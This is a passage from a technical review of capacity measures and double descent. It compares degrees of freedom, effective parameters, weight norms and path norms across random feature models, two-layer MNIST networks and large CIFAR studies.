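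In ridge regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The classical degrees of freedom are the sum of the weights that each label has in the prediction at its own input. In the two-point example with only feature A, the fitted coefficient is (y₁ + 2y₂)/(5 + λ), so y₁ has weight 1/(5 + λ) in the prediction at the input 1, and y₂ has weight 4/(5 + λ) in the prediction at the input 2. The degrees of freedom are therefore 5/(5 + λ). Without a penalty this is 1, the number of coefficients in the model, and with λ = 3 it is 0.625.

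For models in general, the definition is the covariance between each prediction and its own label, summed over the training set and divided by the noise variance σ². Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, explain its use with a theorem by the statistician Bradley Efron. Suppose we keep the training inputs but draw fresh labels for them. The error on the fresh labels exceeds the training error, on average, by

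2σ²/n × degrees of freedom.

Expanding both squared errors shows why. In their difference, every term cancels on average except twice the covariance between each prediction and its training label. Someone who knows the noise variance can therefore estimate the error from the training set alone.

Degrees of freedom cannot distinguish between models that fit the training data exactly. Each such model's prediction at a training point equals the label there, so its degrees of freedom are n, however it behaves elsewhere. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, add that all exact fits have the same error on fresh labels at the training inputs, so this error cannot fall a second time. They suggest this is one reason statisticians, who mostly studied fixed inputs, did not report double descent.

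For large n and d, the degrees of freedom of ridge regression approach a formula without randomness:

df₁ = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ*), or Tr Σ(Σ + λ*)⁻¹ in matrix notation.

Here s_i is the strength of direction i and λ* is the effective penalty from the section on test error and norm. A second version, df₂, squares each term before summing. In random feature models, ν₂ takes the place of λ*, and df₁ and df₂ are the sums D and q from the earlier formulas.

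For example, in linear regression with 500 features of strength 1 and 250 examples, λ* is 1 without a penalty. Each feature then contributes 1/2 to df₁ and 1/4 to df₂, so df₁ is 250 and df₂ is 125. With λ = 50, λ* rises to 1.35, df₁ falls to 213 and df₂ falls to 91.

### Effective parameters on unseen inputs

Curth and colleagues wanted a measure that also describes predictions at new inputs. For each test input, they square the weight of every training label in the prediction, add up the squares and multiply by n. The average over the test inputs is the effective number of parameters. If a model predicts by averaging the labels of the k nearest training examples, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. For least squares with p < n, the same calculation at the training inputs gives p.

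In the two-point example, the effective number of parameters of the minimum-norm fit with three features depends strongly on the test input. At the input 1.5, halfway between the two examples, the labels have weights of 1/2 and 1/2, so the effective number is 1. At the input 3, the weights are −1/6 and 5/3, which gives 5.6. At the training inputs, it is 2. Swapping the two labels changes the norm but none of these numbers.

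Label noise of variance σ² adds variance to the prediction equal to σ² times the sum of squared weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the effective number is therefore the variance part of the test risk multiplied by n/σ². In linear ridge regression this equals n·df₂/(n − df₂). In the example, that is 250 without a penalty and 142 with λ = 50.

The next table applies the three measures to the random feature example with 200 patterns of equal strength, 100 examples and a vanishing penalty.

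| Width p | df₁ | df₂ | Effective parameters | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 100 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 90 | 90 | 40.5 | 900 | 51.5 | 64 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 110 | 100 | 50 | 1,100 | 66 | 66 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 111 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| far wider | 100 | 50 | 100 | 6 | 6 |

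Both versions of the degrees of freedom stop changing at p = n, so plotting risk against either one puts all the wide models on one vertical line. The effective number of parameters goes to infinity at the threshold and then falls, as the norm does. It doesn't determine the risk either, since the model with 50 features and the infinitely wide one both have 100 effective parameters, but their risks are 16 and 6. Label noise contributes 1 to each risk, and the rest is bias.

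Past the threshold, the formulas reduce to

effective parameters = n·df₂/(n − df₂) + n²/(p − n).

R and N also depend on the width only through 1/(p − n). Test risk is therefore a straight line when plotted against effective parameters, as it is against the norm. For wide models without a penalty, the two axes differ only in offset and scale, even though only the norm depends on the labels.

### Two ways to add a parameter

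Curth and colleagues used their measure to revisit the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, in which the error of random Fourier features peaks at p = n. They argue that the width axis in that experiment combines two different axes.

They prove that the minimum-norm fit with p > n features is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the inputs to find the n perpendicular directions along which the features vary, called principal components. The second runs ordinary least squares on those n components. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n beyond the threshold, and additional features, which they call excess features, only improve the components.

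This lets us vary the two numbers separately. If we hold the excess fixed and fit more components, we get the textbook U-shaped error curve. If we hold the number of components fixed and add excess features, the error falls and levels off without rising. The double descent curve comes from increasing the number of components up to p = n and then increasing the excess.

Curth and colleagues could move the peak in test error by switching earlier from one way of adding parameters to the other, and they could also remove it. Switching back and forth produced curves with several peaks, some of them at p > n. Test error also fell a second time in models that never fitted the training data exactly. Decision trees behaved similarly. In the original experiment, a single tree grows until it can grow no further, and after that the parameter count rises because more trees are averaged.

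When they plotted test error against effective parameters, the part of the curve past the threshold folded back to the left, which they describe as a return to the classical U-shaped curve. In the MNIST models, excess features lowered both the test error and the effective number of parameters.

However, the folded curve need not retrace its first half. In the random feature example with decaying strengths, the infinitely wide model has about 50 effective parameters, as many as a narrow model with 33 features, but less than an eighth of the narrow model's risk. The word "convex" describes the curve along each axis separately better than it describes the whole curve.

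The re-analysis also doesn't replace the explanation that small singular values cause the peak. Curth and colleagues found that excess features make the smallest singular values of the feature table much larger, which is why the components improve. Using fewer than n components discards the directions with the smallest singular values, so it works much like a ridge penalty. In minimum-norm regression, the switch of axes at p = n happens automatically, because n examples cannot determine more than n coefficients.

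### Matching a model to a simpler one

Patil and colleagues define a model's complexity by comparing it to a family of reference models that have d parameters. The model's complexity is the d at which the reference model matches it on a chosen quantity, such as the optimism (the gap between test and training error). If the reference is least squares and the test uses fresh labels at the training inputs, matching the optimism gives the classical degrees of freedom.

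They then replace that test with one on new inputs. For least squares on d normally distributed features, the optimism is

σ² (d/n + d/(n − d − 1)),

whatever the true weights and however the features are correlated. With n = 100 it is 1.5σ² at d = 50 and 10.9σ² at d = 90, where the fixed-input version gives 1.0σ² and 1.8σ². To measure a model, we work out its optimism and solve for d, which always lies between 0 and n − 1.

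Their intrinsic version trains the model on labels that are pure noise. For exact fits that are linear in the labels, the optimism is then σ²(1 + effective number/n), so this version is the measure of Curth and colleagues on a different scale. In the table's example, the infinitely wide model has about 58 intrinsic degrees of freedom and the model with 110 features has about 91. Below the threshold the intrinsic number is p, so the infinitely wide model overfits noise about as badly as least squares with 58 features.

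The emergent version uses the real labels, and so includes the bias. An exact fit has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error. Its emergent degrees of freedom are therefore the test error in other units, and a plot of one against the other can only rise. Patil and colleagues state that they first estimate the test error, for instance by cross-validation, and then calculate the degrees of freedom from it. This gives a readable unit for comparing very different models, but it cannot predict how well an exact fit will do.

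Nakkiran and a different group of co-authors proposed another measure, the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches close to zero training error on average. They conjecture that test error peaks when this number is about equal to n. A random feature model without a penalty can fit up to p examples exactly, so its effective model complexity is p, and plotting test error against it gives the familiar double descent curve.

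The measure is more useful for networks, where training time also affects how many examples a model can fit. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory post about the paper, describes a single network whose test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. A parameter count cannot explain this pattern. The conjecture concerns where the peak lies and does not provide an axis on which it disappears.

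### Should the axis depend on the target?

Wang and colleagues compared three of these axes on linear regression with d = 1,000 features and a varying number of examples. The strengths fell like 1/i, the true weights fell like i^(−1.5), and the noise variance was 0.0004. Double descent still appeared when they plotted test risk against df₁ or df₂. More examples lower λ*, so both sums keep rising while the risk falls, rises and falls again.

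This result is less informative than it seems because, without a penalty, df₁ equals n until n reaches d, so over that range plotting against df₁ is the same as plotting against sample size. If n were fixed and width varied, the second fall would appear as the vertical line described above.

Wang and colleagues object that effective parameters miss the bias. According to the formulas without a penalty, the bias in this problem is more than ten times the variance at 100 examples but only a small fraction of it at 500. The effective number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the risk at 100 examples and a good one at 500. Wang and colleagues conclude that both measures are less suitable than the norm.

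Whether leaving out the bias is a fault depends on what a capacity measure is for. The parameter count leaves it out too. The textbook U-shaped curve comes from plotting total error against a quantity that tracks variance, while bias falls as that quantity grows. Any measure that included the bias would have to depend on the target.

The norm depends partly on the learned signal. But its formula also includes the test error, so part of the neat relationship between risk and norm near the threshold comes from having the test error on both axes.

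The norm is also available only after we have collected the labels and fitted the model. We can calculate the classical degrees of freedom of ridge regression from the inputs, the features and λ alone. The effective number also requires test inputs, but no test labels. Both can therefore guide the choice of width or penalty before we collect any labels.

### When an axis is more than a redrawing

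Recht's complaint that someone free to define capacity can see any curve applies to all of these measures. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, also argues against expecting a U-shaped curve at all, because nothing in the decomposition of error into bias and variance forces one term to rise when the other falls.

Any set of fitted models with different test errors can be ordered to give a U, a steady rise or a zigzag if a model's position in the order is called its capacity. Curth and colleagues showed this in practice by adding the same raw parameters in different orders, which produced curves with several peaks. They conclude that the raw parameter count is a poor axis, but a sceptic could reply that finding a better-looking axis proves little.

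Plotting test error against a capacity measure is informative only if the plot could have turned out badly. At a minimum, we should choose the measure before seeing the test errors and calculate it without them, which rules out the emergent degrees of freedom for exact fits. A much harder requirement is that models with the same value of the measure should have the same test error, whatever their width and penalty. None of the measures meets this requirement, as the φ curve already showed for the norm. In the table above, models with 100 effective parameters have risks of 16 and 6, and models with a df₁ of 100 can have any risk from 6 upwards.

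A measure can still be useful if it ranks models correctly within a limited class. Curth and colleagues tested effective parameters this way on gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They varied the size of the trees and the learning rate, and kept only the models that reached almost zero training error. Those with fewer effective parameters on the test inputs tended to have lower test error. They call the evidence anecdotal, but the measure could have ranked the models wrongly, and computing it required no test labels. For random feature models past the threshold, the formulas guarantee that models with fewer effective parameters or a smaller norm have lower test error, as long as the data stay fixed and there is no penalty.

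The other serious test is to compare a curve with models it was not derived for, such as networks that train both layers. For the random-feature curve, this means checking the slope of the wide branch and its position relative to the narrow branch.

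## Two-layer networks on MNIST: four norms compared with the random-feature curve

The φ curve applies to networks with a frozen first layer, whereas ordinary training changes both layers. In an appendix to the φ curve paper, Wang and colleagues trained both layers of two-layer networks and measured the size of the weights with four norms to see which gave a curve like the one for random features.

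### The experiment

The training set contained 4,000 MNIST images, split evenly between the ten digits. To imitate noisy data, Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels. Each network had one hidden layer, ten outputs and bias terms (adjustable constants). They trained it for 2,000 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updated the weights after each batch of 128 images, using a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.95. They varied the number of hidden neurons, trained ten networks at each width, and measured squared error on the training and test images.

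The test loss followed the usual double descent pattern as the networks widened, and the peak was higher when more labels were wrong.

We can estimate where the peak should be by comparing the number of parameters with the number of values to fit. Fitting ten outputs on 4,000 images means matching 40,000 numbers. A network with p hidden neurons has 795p + 10 weights and biases, so the two counts are equal at about 50 neurons. With a frozen first layer, each output would have only p trainable weights to match 4,000 numbers, so the peak would be at about 4,000 neurons. Counting parameters is only a rule of thumb for networks that are not linear in their weights.

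### The four measures

Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, whose row w_j holds the 784 weights into hidden neuron j. Let V be the matrix of output weights, whose column v_j holds the ten weights out of neuron j. W₀ and V₀ are the values of W and V before training, and ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

- Frobenius norm: ‖W‖_F² + ‖V‖_F².
- Frobenius distance: ‖W − W₀‖_F² + ‖V − V₀‖_F².
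- Spectral complexity: ‖W‖‖V‖ × [(‖W‖₂,₁/‖W‖)^(2/3) + (‖V‖₂,₁/‖V‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2). Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of its columns.
- Path norm: Σ_j ‖w_j‖²‖v_j‖², leaving out the biases.

Wang and colleagues calculate the path norm by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. Each route from an input to an output then contributes the product of its two squared weights. The path norms in the section on bounds use lengths instead of squared lengths, and this difference matters.

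Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced path-based regularisation in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. They asked whether limiting the size of the weights can control capacity regardless of the network's width. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. This rescaling changes the Frobenius norm but not the path norm, because every path through the neuron uses one incoming and one outgoing weight.

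They also showed that limiting the path norm is equivalent to limiting the length of the weights into each neuron. With two layers, we can rescale every hidden neuron so that the weights into it have length 1. The output weights then carry all the remaining size, and their squares add up to the path norm.

### The results

| Measure | As the network widens | Test loss plotted against the measure |
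|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rises throughout, more slowly past the threshold | Double descent remains |
| Frobenius distance | Rises to the threshold, then falls gently and finally seems to rise | Wide networks bunch together |
| Spectral complexity | Rises throughout | Double descent remains |
| Path norm | Rises to the threshold, then falls | U shape for narrow networks, a rising and nearly straight line for wide ones |

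A measure that always rises with width only stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis, so it cannot remove the second descent. The path norm rises up to the threshold and then falls, so the plot has two branches, as it does with N in random feature models. Wang and colleagues found these two branches at all three noise levels. They conclude that the path norm is the most suitable of these measures and that the relationship between test loss and norm is not limited to random feature models. They also report that their ranking agrees with Jiang and colleagues' large 2019 comparison of measures.

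### Why the Frobenius norm keeps rising

The appendix reports these patterns without explaining them, but the starting weights account for the first row of the table. This calculation is not in the paper. Wang and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which draws the weights of a layer at random with variance 2/(number of inputs + number of outputs). The first layer has dp weights with variance 2/(d + p), so before training its squared weights add up to about

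2dp/(d + p).

The same sum for the output layer is 20p/(p + 10), which never exceeds 20. The next table gives both sums for d = 784, along with the path norm of the untrained network, 40dp/((p + 10)(d + p)).

| Hidden neurons p | First layer, sum of squares | Output layer, sum of squares | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 94 | 17 | 31 |
| 100 | 177 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 879 | 20 | 17 |
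| 10,000 | 1,454 | 20 | 3 |

The first-layer sum rises with width and flattens towards 2d = 1,568. Wang and colleagues describe the same shape for the trained networks. Any signal in the output weights is a small addition to the much larger first-layer sum, which depends only on the width.

Earlier experiments support this explanation. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) trained two-layer ReLU networks of many widths. As width increased, the Frobenius norm of the first layer fell and then grew, and the paper attributes the growth to the random initialisation. The Frobenius norm of the output layer fell slightly with width.

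*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes the same point with a theorem. An untrained network has not been fitted to the data, so the gap between its training and test error does not depend on its width. But the product of its layers' squared Frobenius norms grows at least like the width to the power D − 2, where D is the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. A norm measured from zero can therefore grow with width even when the gap does not. For two layers the exponent is zero, so the theorem gives no growth, but the sum that Wang and colleagues use still grows, as the table shows.

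The failure in this experiment is consistent with the theory behind the Frobenius norm. Neyshabur and colleagues define the norm of a function as the smallest value among all the weight settings that produce it, and they proved that limiting this Frobenius norm controls capacity at any width. In a two-layer ReLU network, the best rescaling of neuron j makes ‖w_j‖ equal to ‖v_j‖ and reduces the neuron's share of the squared Frobenius norm to 2‖w_j‖‖v_j‖. Training with stochastic gradient descent leaves the first layer close to its random starting size, far from this balance.

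Spectral complexity has a similar problem. Each new hidden neuron adds a column to V, and so adds a term to the sum of column lengths. Before training, that sum grows roughly like √p while the stretch factors ‖W‖ and ‖V‖ level off.

Subtracting the starting weights removes this background. According to *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), stochastic gradient descent keeps the distance from initialisation at a value independent of width. The distance could therefore reasonably explain why wide networks don't overfit more than narrow ones, but it is a poor way to rank wide networks against each other. N also levels off in very wide random feature models, so levelling off is not a fault in itself. The late rise that Wang and colleagues saw is harder to reconcile with the φ curve, because a larger norm means a higher loss on the curve's wide branch.

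### Why the path norm turns round

We can also work out what the path norm should do if the first layer stays frozen. This derivation is not in the paper either, and it again ignores the biases. Suppose that every row of W has the same length ρ. This nearly holds under Xavier initialisation, where the squared lengths of the rows typically differ by about 5% or less. The path norm is then

Σ_j ‖w_j‖²‖v_j‖² = ρ² Σ_j ‖v_j‖².

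The random feature model writes its output weights as a_j/√p, so v_j = a_j/√p and the path norm equals ρ²‖a‖²/p. With ReLU features we can rescale the neurons so that ρ = 1, which gives

path norm = N/p,

where N now adds up the squared weights of all ten outputs. The first layer multiplies every output weight by the same constant, so its random size cannot hide what the output weights do. In the Frobenius norm, the first layer is a separate term that can.

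The factor 1/p changes the shape of the curve. For wide models without a penalty, N = N_∞ × p/(p − n), so the path norm is N_∞/(p − n) and the risk is

R = R_∞ + nλ_n × path norm.

The wide branch is still a straight line, but it now ends at a path norm of zero instead of N_∞. The next table shows the result of the division for the earlier example with decaying strengths and n = 100.

| Width p | Norm N | N/p | Risk R |
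|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| 48 | 12.6 | 0.26 | 0.137 |
| 80 | 45 | 0.56 | 0.233 |
| 100 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 200 | 21.6 | 0.11 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| far wider | 10.8 | 0 | 0.017 |

The risk of the narrow models traces a U when plotted against N. The curve first drops almost vertically when N/p is used instead, because the risk falls from 0.341 to 0.137 while N/p barely changes. Measured this way, very wide models have smaller norms than all the narrow ones in the table. The path norm therefore looks like a better guide to test error than N, although the models and their predictions are the same.

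### The missing factor of width

Because the path norm is divided by p, it can fall without any change in the function. As with the copied features in the first worked example, replacing each hidden neuron with two copies and halving the output weights leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the path norm.

The theory of Neyshabur and colleagues allows for this. They measure the length of the weights into each neuron with an exponent r (2 for ordinary length) and combine the neurons with an exponent q. A bound on the result controls capacity independently of the width when 1/r + 1/q is at least 1. The Frobenius norm has r = q = 2 and qualifies. The path norm corresponds to r = 2 with q infinite, so the sum is only 1/2, and their bound on Rademacher complexity picks up a factor of √p. For a two-layer network, it is proportional to

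√(p × path norm/n).

When the first layer is frozen, p times the path norm equals N, which gives the √(N/n) in the random-feature bound. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) includes the same width factors in its capacity formula for the path norm and calls the dependence on the number of hidden units unavoidable.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues plot the path norm without the factor of p, so some of its fall in wide networks may come from spreading the same function over more neurons. Multiplying each value by the network's width would be an easy check. If the wide branch remained, the match with the φ curve would be much more convincing.

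Researchers also disagree about whether a capacity measure should depend on how a network represents its function. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues note that the same function can have different path norms, and both treat this as a reason to use the path norm. Their versions use unsquared weights, so copying neurons does not raise the norm, but adding two neurons that cancel each other still would. The test error would not change, so a measure of a network's complexity need not measure how well it will do on new data.

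### How strong is the match?

The experiment uses one small dataset, one optimiser, one initialisation and one training length, and varies only the width and the amount of label noise. Every measure is therefore close to a function of width, and the loss curve will fold into two branches when plotted against any measure that happens to peak near the threshold.

The untrained path norm already has such a peak. By the formula above, it is highest at p = √(10d), or about 89 neurons, in the same region as the estimated threshold of 50. If the path norms of the trained networks are far above the untrained peak of 32, the starting values hardly matter. Otherwise, part of the rise and fall comes from Xavier initialisation. Plotting the path norm before and after training would show how much comes from initialisation and how much from training.

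Wang and colleagues had the φ curve, tried four measures, and preferred the one that reproduced it. This comparison also doesn't meet the last section's requirement that a capacity measure be fixed before anyone sees the test errors. The N/p argument is an independent reason to try the path norm, although it also came after the plots. Even a perfect match would have the same problem as N, since a narrow and a wide network can have the same path norm and different losses.

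The three noise levels allow a stricter test of whether training changed the features. In a random feature model, the slope of the wide branch depends on the features and on n, but not on the labels. If training did not change the features, the wide branches for networks trained with 10%, 20% and 30% corrupted labels would be parallel lines. Wang and colleagues report nearly linear wide branches at each noise level but do not compare their slopes. Equal slopes would be hard to explain by the choice of axis, while different slopes would suggest that the noise had changed what the first layer learned.

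In 2026, Lei and Xie measured the path norm relative to the starting weights, using the unsquared version Σ ‖v_j‖‖w_j − w_j⁰‖ for a single output, where w_j⁰ is the starting value of w_j. In their MNIST networks it was much smaller than the standard path norm and hardly changed with the width, so it could not trace the wide branch. But Lei and Xie trained on correct labels and stopped early, so their networks may have had no peak. The measure also cannot reduce to N, because it is zero when the first layer is frozen.

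### Width sweeps from 2026

Three other papers from 2026 vary the width of two-layer networks, but they do not repeat the comparison of norms.

*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks whose activation squares its input. The test error has no peak when the penalty on the weights is strong, but develops a pronounced one near interpolation as the penalty weakens. Random feature models respond to the ridge penalty in the same way, so this effect doesn't seem to depend on freezing the first layer.

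In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), ReLU networks trained on MNIST with a different optimiser, AdamW, show only the second descent. Their training error is negligible, and their test error falls steadily with width for every training set size. The missing peak doesn't count against the φ curve, because networks that are all past the threshold would lie on a single branch.

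The results in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) are more awkward. In networks with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the second descent ran from about 50 to 1,000 hidden neurons, and then the test error rose again. When the first layer was frozen and only the output weights were trained, networks with 4,000 to 8,000 neurons fitted the training data perfectly but had very large test errors.

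The starting weights are a likely cause. At every width, the frozen networks started with random first-layer weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 and output weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The resulting path norm grows in proportion to the width, and at 4,000 neurons it starts at about 78,000, compared with 6.5 under Xavier initialisation. As in the earlier random feature models, a wide network keeps most of the randomness in its starting output weights, which adds random errors on new images. Retraining with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 epochs gave low test errors and brought double descent back. The MNIST comparison of norms used only one set of training choices, so it could come out differently under another.

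### What training the first layer changes

The formulas for the φ curve assume a fixed list of patterns with fixed strengths, but training the first layer can change that list to suit the task. In the extreme case of the single-neuron target from the section on bounds, one trained neuron can represent the target, while a random feature model would need an infinite norm.

The disadvantage also shows in the amount of data needed. Liu and colleagues study functions that two-layer networks can represent with a bounded path norm. For the hardest of these, the risk of any kernel method shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. For images with 784 pixels, going from one example to 4,000 would lower that bound by about 1%. Random features do far better than this on MNIST, so recognising digits is far from the worst case.

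In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a fully trained network can gain. They generate labels with a two-layer target network with random weights, add noise, and have a second network of the same shape learn the target. The width is proportional to the input dimension d, and the number of examples to d². In this setting they can derive the lowest possible error.

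Barbier and colleagues compare a network with 150 inputs, 75 hidden neurons and 11,325 trainable weights to a random feature model with 33,750 features and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. The random feature model has about three times as many parameters as the network but a higher test error. With enough data, the hidden neurons of the optimal network align with the neurons of the target, which they call specialisation. The random feature model cannot do this because its first layer is frozen, and extra features do not make up for it.

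This is an upper limit on what training can achieve. To reach the optimal error in simulations, Barbier and colleagues started their sampling algorithm close to the target weights, which nobody knows in practice. Ordinary training can settle on worse solutions, depending on the target, in particular on whether the target's output weights take only a few distinct values.

The advantage also depends on the amount of data. Barbier and colleagues review results showing that networks learn only weak features and perform like a well-tuned kernel method when their width and number of examples are both proportional to d. The MNIST experiment has 4,000 examples and 784 inputs, so n is about 5d but less than 1% of d². By this measure, its networks should behave much like random feature models, and their match with the φ curve would be unsurprising. However, the theory assumes that inputs vary equally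 in all directions, and MNIST images vary mostly along a few dozen. If we take the effective dimension to be 50, its square is 2,500, so 4,000 examples are more than enough for specialisation. Varying the number of training images as well as the width would help to show which description fits.

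## Deep networks: norms that change with data, optimiser and training time

Other studies, unlike the MNIST experiment, have varied the architecture, the optimiser, the number of training examples n and the length of training. Norms change with all four, often in ways the random-feature curve does not predict.

### Thousands of networks trained in different ways

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay (a ridge-like penalty on all the weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Repeat runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000.

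Training stopped for each network when its cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class, reached 0.01. Nearly all of the networks then classified over 99% of the training images correctly, so the gap between test and training error was close to the test error.

For each of more than 40 measures, Jiang and colleagues checked how often the network with the larger value also had the larger gap. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if this always happens, −1 if it never happens and 0 for random guessing. A measure with correlation c orders a share (1 + c)/2 of all pairs correctly.

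| Measure | All pairs | Pairs that differ only in width |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.178 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.073 | −0.170 |
| Frobenius distance from the start | −0.263 | −0.166 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.240 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.171 |
| A sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.269 |

The path norm put 69% of pairs in the right order, the best result among the norms, as on MNIST. Most of its success came from depth, where its correlation was 0.934. Its average correlation over the other six settings was only 0.21, or about 60% of pairs. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would have a correlation of 0.362 over all pairs, or about 68% in the right order, almost as many as the path norm.

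The width column is closest to the random-feature curve. The path norm scores 0.178, barely more than the 0.171 from predicting that the wider network has the smaller gap.

The network with the larger spectral complexity did better in 77% of pairs, the opposite of what would be expected of a capacity measure. More dropout reduced the gap but increased the Frobenius norm, the distance from the initial weights and the spectral complexity, while the path norm tended to fall with the gap.

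Averages like these can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested the worst-case performance of 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Each measure had at least one set of training conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Sharpness and complexity together

Sharpness in the table is a measure of how easily small changes to the trained weights raise the training loss. Jiang and colleagues found that multiplying sharpness by a weight norm brought little benefit. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formula was the problem. They kept the two numbers separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one had lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. A pair is a contradiction if that network has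 the larger gap between test and training loss. Random guessing would give contradictions in 50% of pairs.

In one study, researchers tested four complexity measures, including the path norm and a function norm. They calculated the function norm by running the network on a fixed set of inputs, subtracting the average output at each input and taking the root of the sum of squares. Two networks that compute the same function have the same function norm, however different their weights. For each type of network, the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept at least 24 networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

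The next table gives the share of contradictions when each norm is paired with a sharpness measure that uses large changes to the weights. All the networks were trained with SGD, except those in the last row.

| Networks | Function norm | Length of the weights | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
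| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 31.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Four groups pooled, same data and optimiser | 2.1% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| Eight groups pooled, different optimisers | 6.6% | 27.0% | 25.8% |

The path norm works reasonably well within most groups, but much worse when the comparison mixes architectures. The function norm works in both cases. None of the measures works for the WideResNet without batch normalisation.

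Each of these rates is for a norm paired with a sharpness measure, so the norms are only partly responsible for them. For the VGG-13 without batch normalisation, all three norms give about 3%, which suggests that the low rates come mostly from sharpness. When sharpness is measured using only tiny changes to the weights, the path norm's rate for the same networks is 66.7%, worse than guessing.

The function norm is closely related to the expected squared prediction of a random feature model. At infinite width, this expectation follows the formula for N without the division by the pattern strengths s_i, so it also contains both the learned signal and the test error.

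It also succeeds for a less interesting reason. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in cross-entropy loss, and doubling all of a network's outputs roughly doubles the loss on each confident mistake without changing any classifications. A network with large outputs can therefore have a larger gap in loss than another network without making more errors. Repeating the comparison with error rates would show how much this matters.

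Together, the two studies support one feature of the random-feature curve. Among networks of one kind that fit their training data, a smaller path norm usually goes with a smaller gap, as on the wide branch. They do not support a single curve across architectures. Neither tests the narrow branch, because both keep only networks that nearly fit their training data. Both fix the number of examples within each dataset, as in the theory, but their networks learn their features, minimise cross-entropy and need not end at a minimum-norm solution.

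### The path norm as the training set grows

Even in theory, N can change greatly with n. In the earlier example of an infinitely wide model that fits noisy labels, N kept growing while the risk fell. For trained networks, whether N grows or shrinks with n can depend on the optimiser.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 100 to 50,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. Adam, one of the two optimisers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

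| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was about the same in all three cases. Part of each fall comes from their definition of the path norm, which divides by √n and so lowers it 22-fold over this range. The rest comes from the trained weights.

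The path norm also depends on when training stops. With SGD, the network classified every training image correctly after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then slowly fell from about 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after the network had fitted every training image at about pass 114. With Adam at the lower learning rate, it dropped quickly and later rose moderately. Stopping the same run at different points could therefore give quite different norms for networks with similar test error.

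The experiments with wrong labels are the hardest to reconcile with random features, where label noise can only add to the expected N. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with that share.

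To measure fragility, Zhang and Louis compared runs whose test errors differed by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points and calculated how much each measure varied between them. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, both optimisers, eight random seeds and two stopping rules. One rule stopped training at the first pass with every training image classified correctly, and the other when the training loss fell below 0.01. After they subtracted the variation due to random seeds, path norms were among the unstable measures. The parameter count scored zero, the best possible, but only because training does not change it, so a capacity measure needs more than stability.

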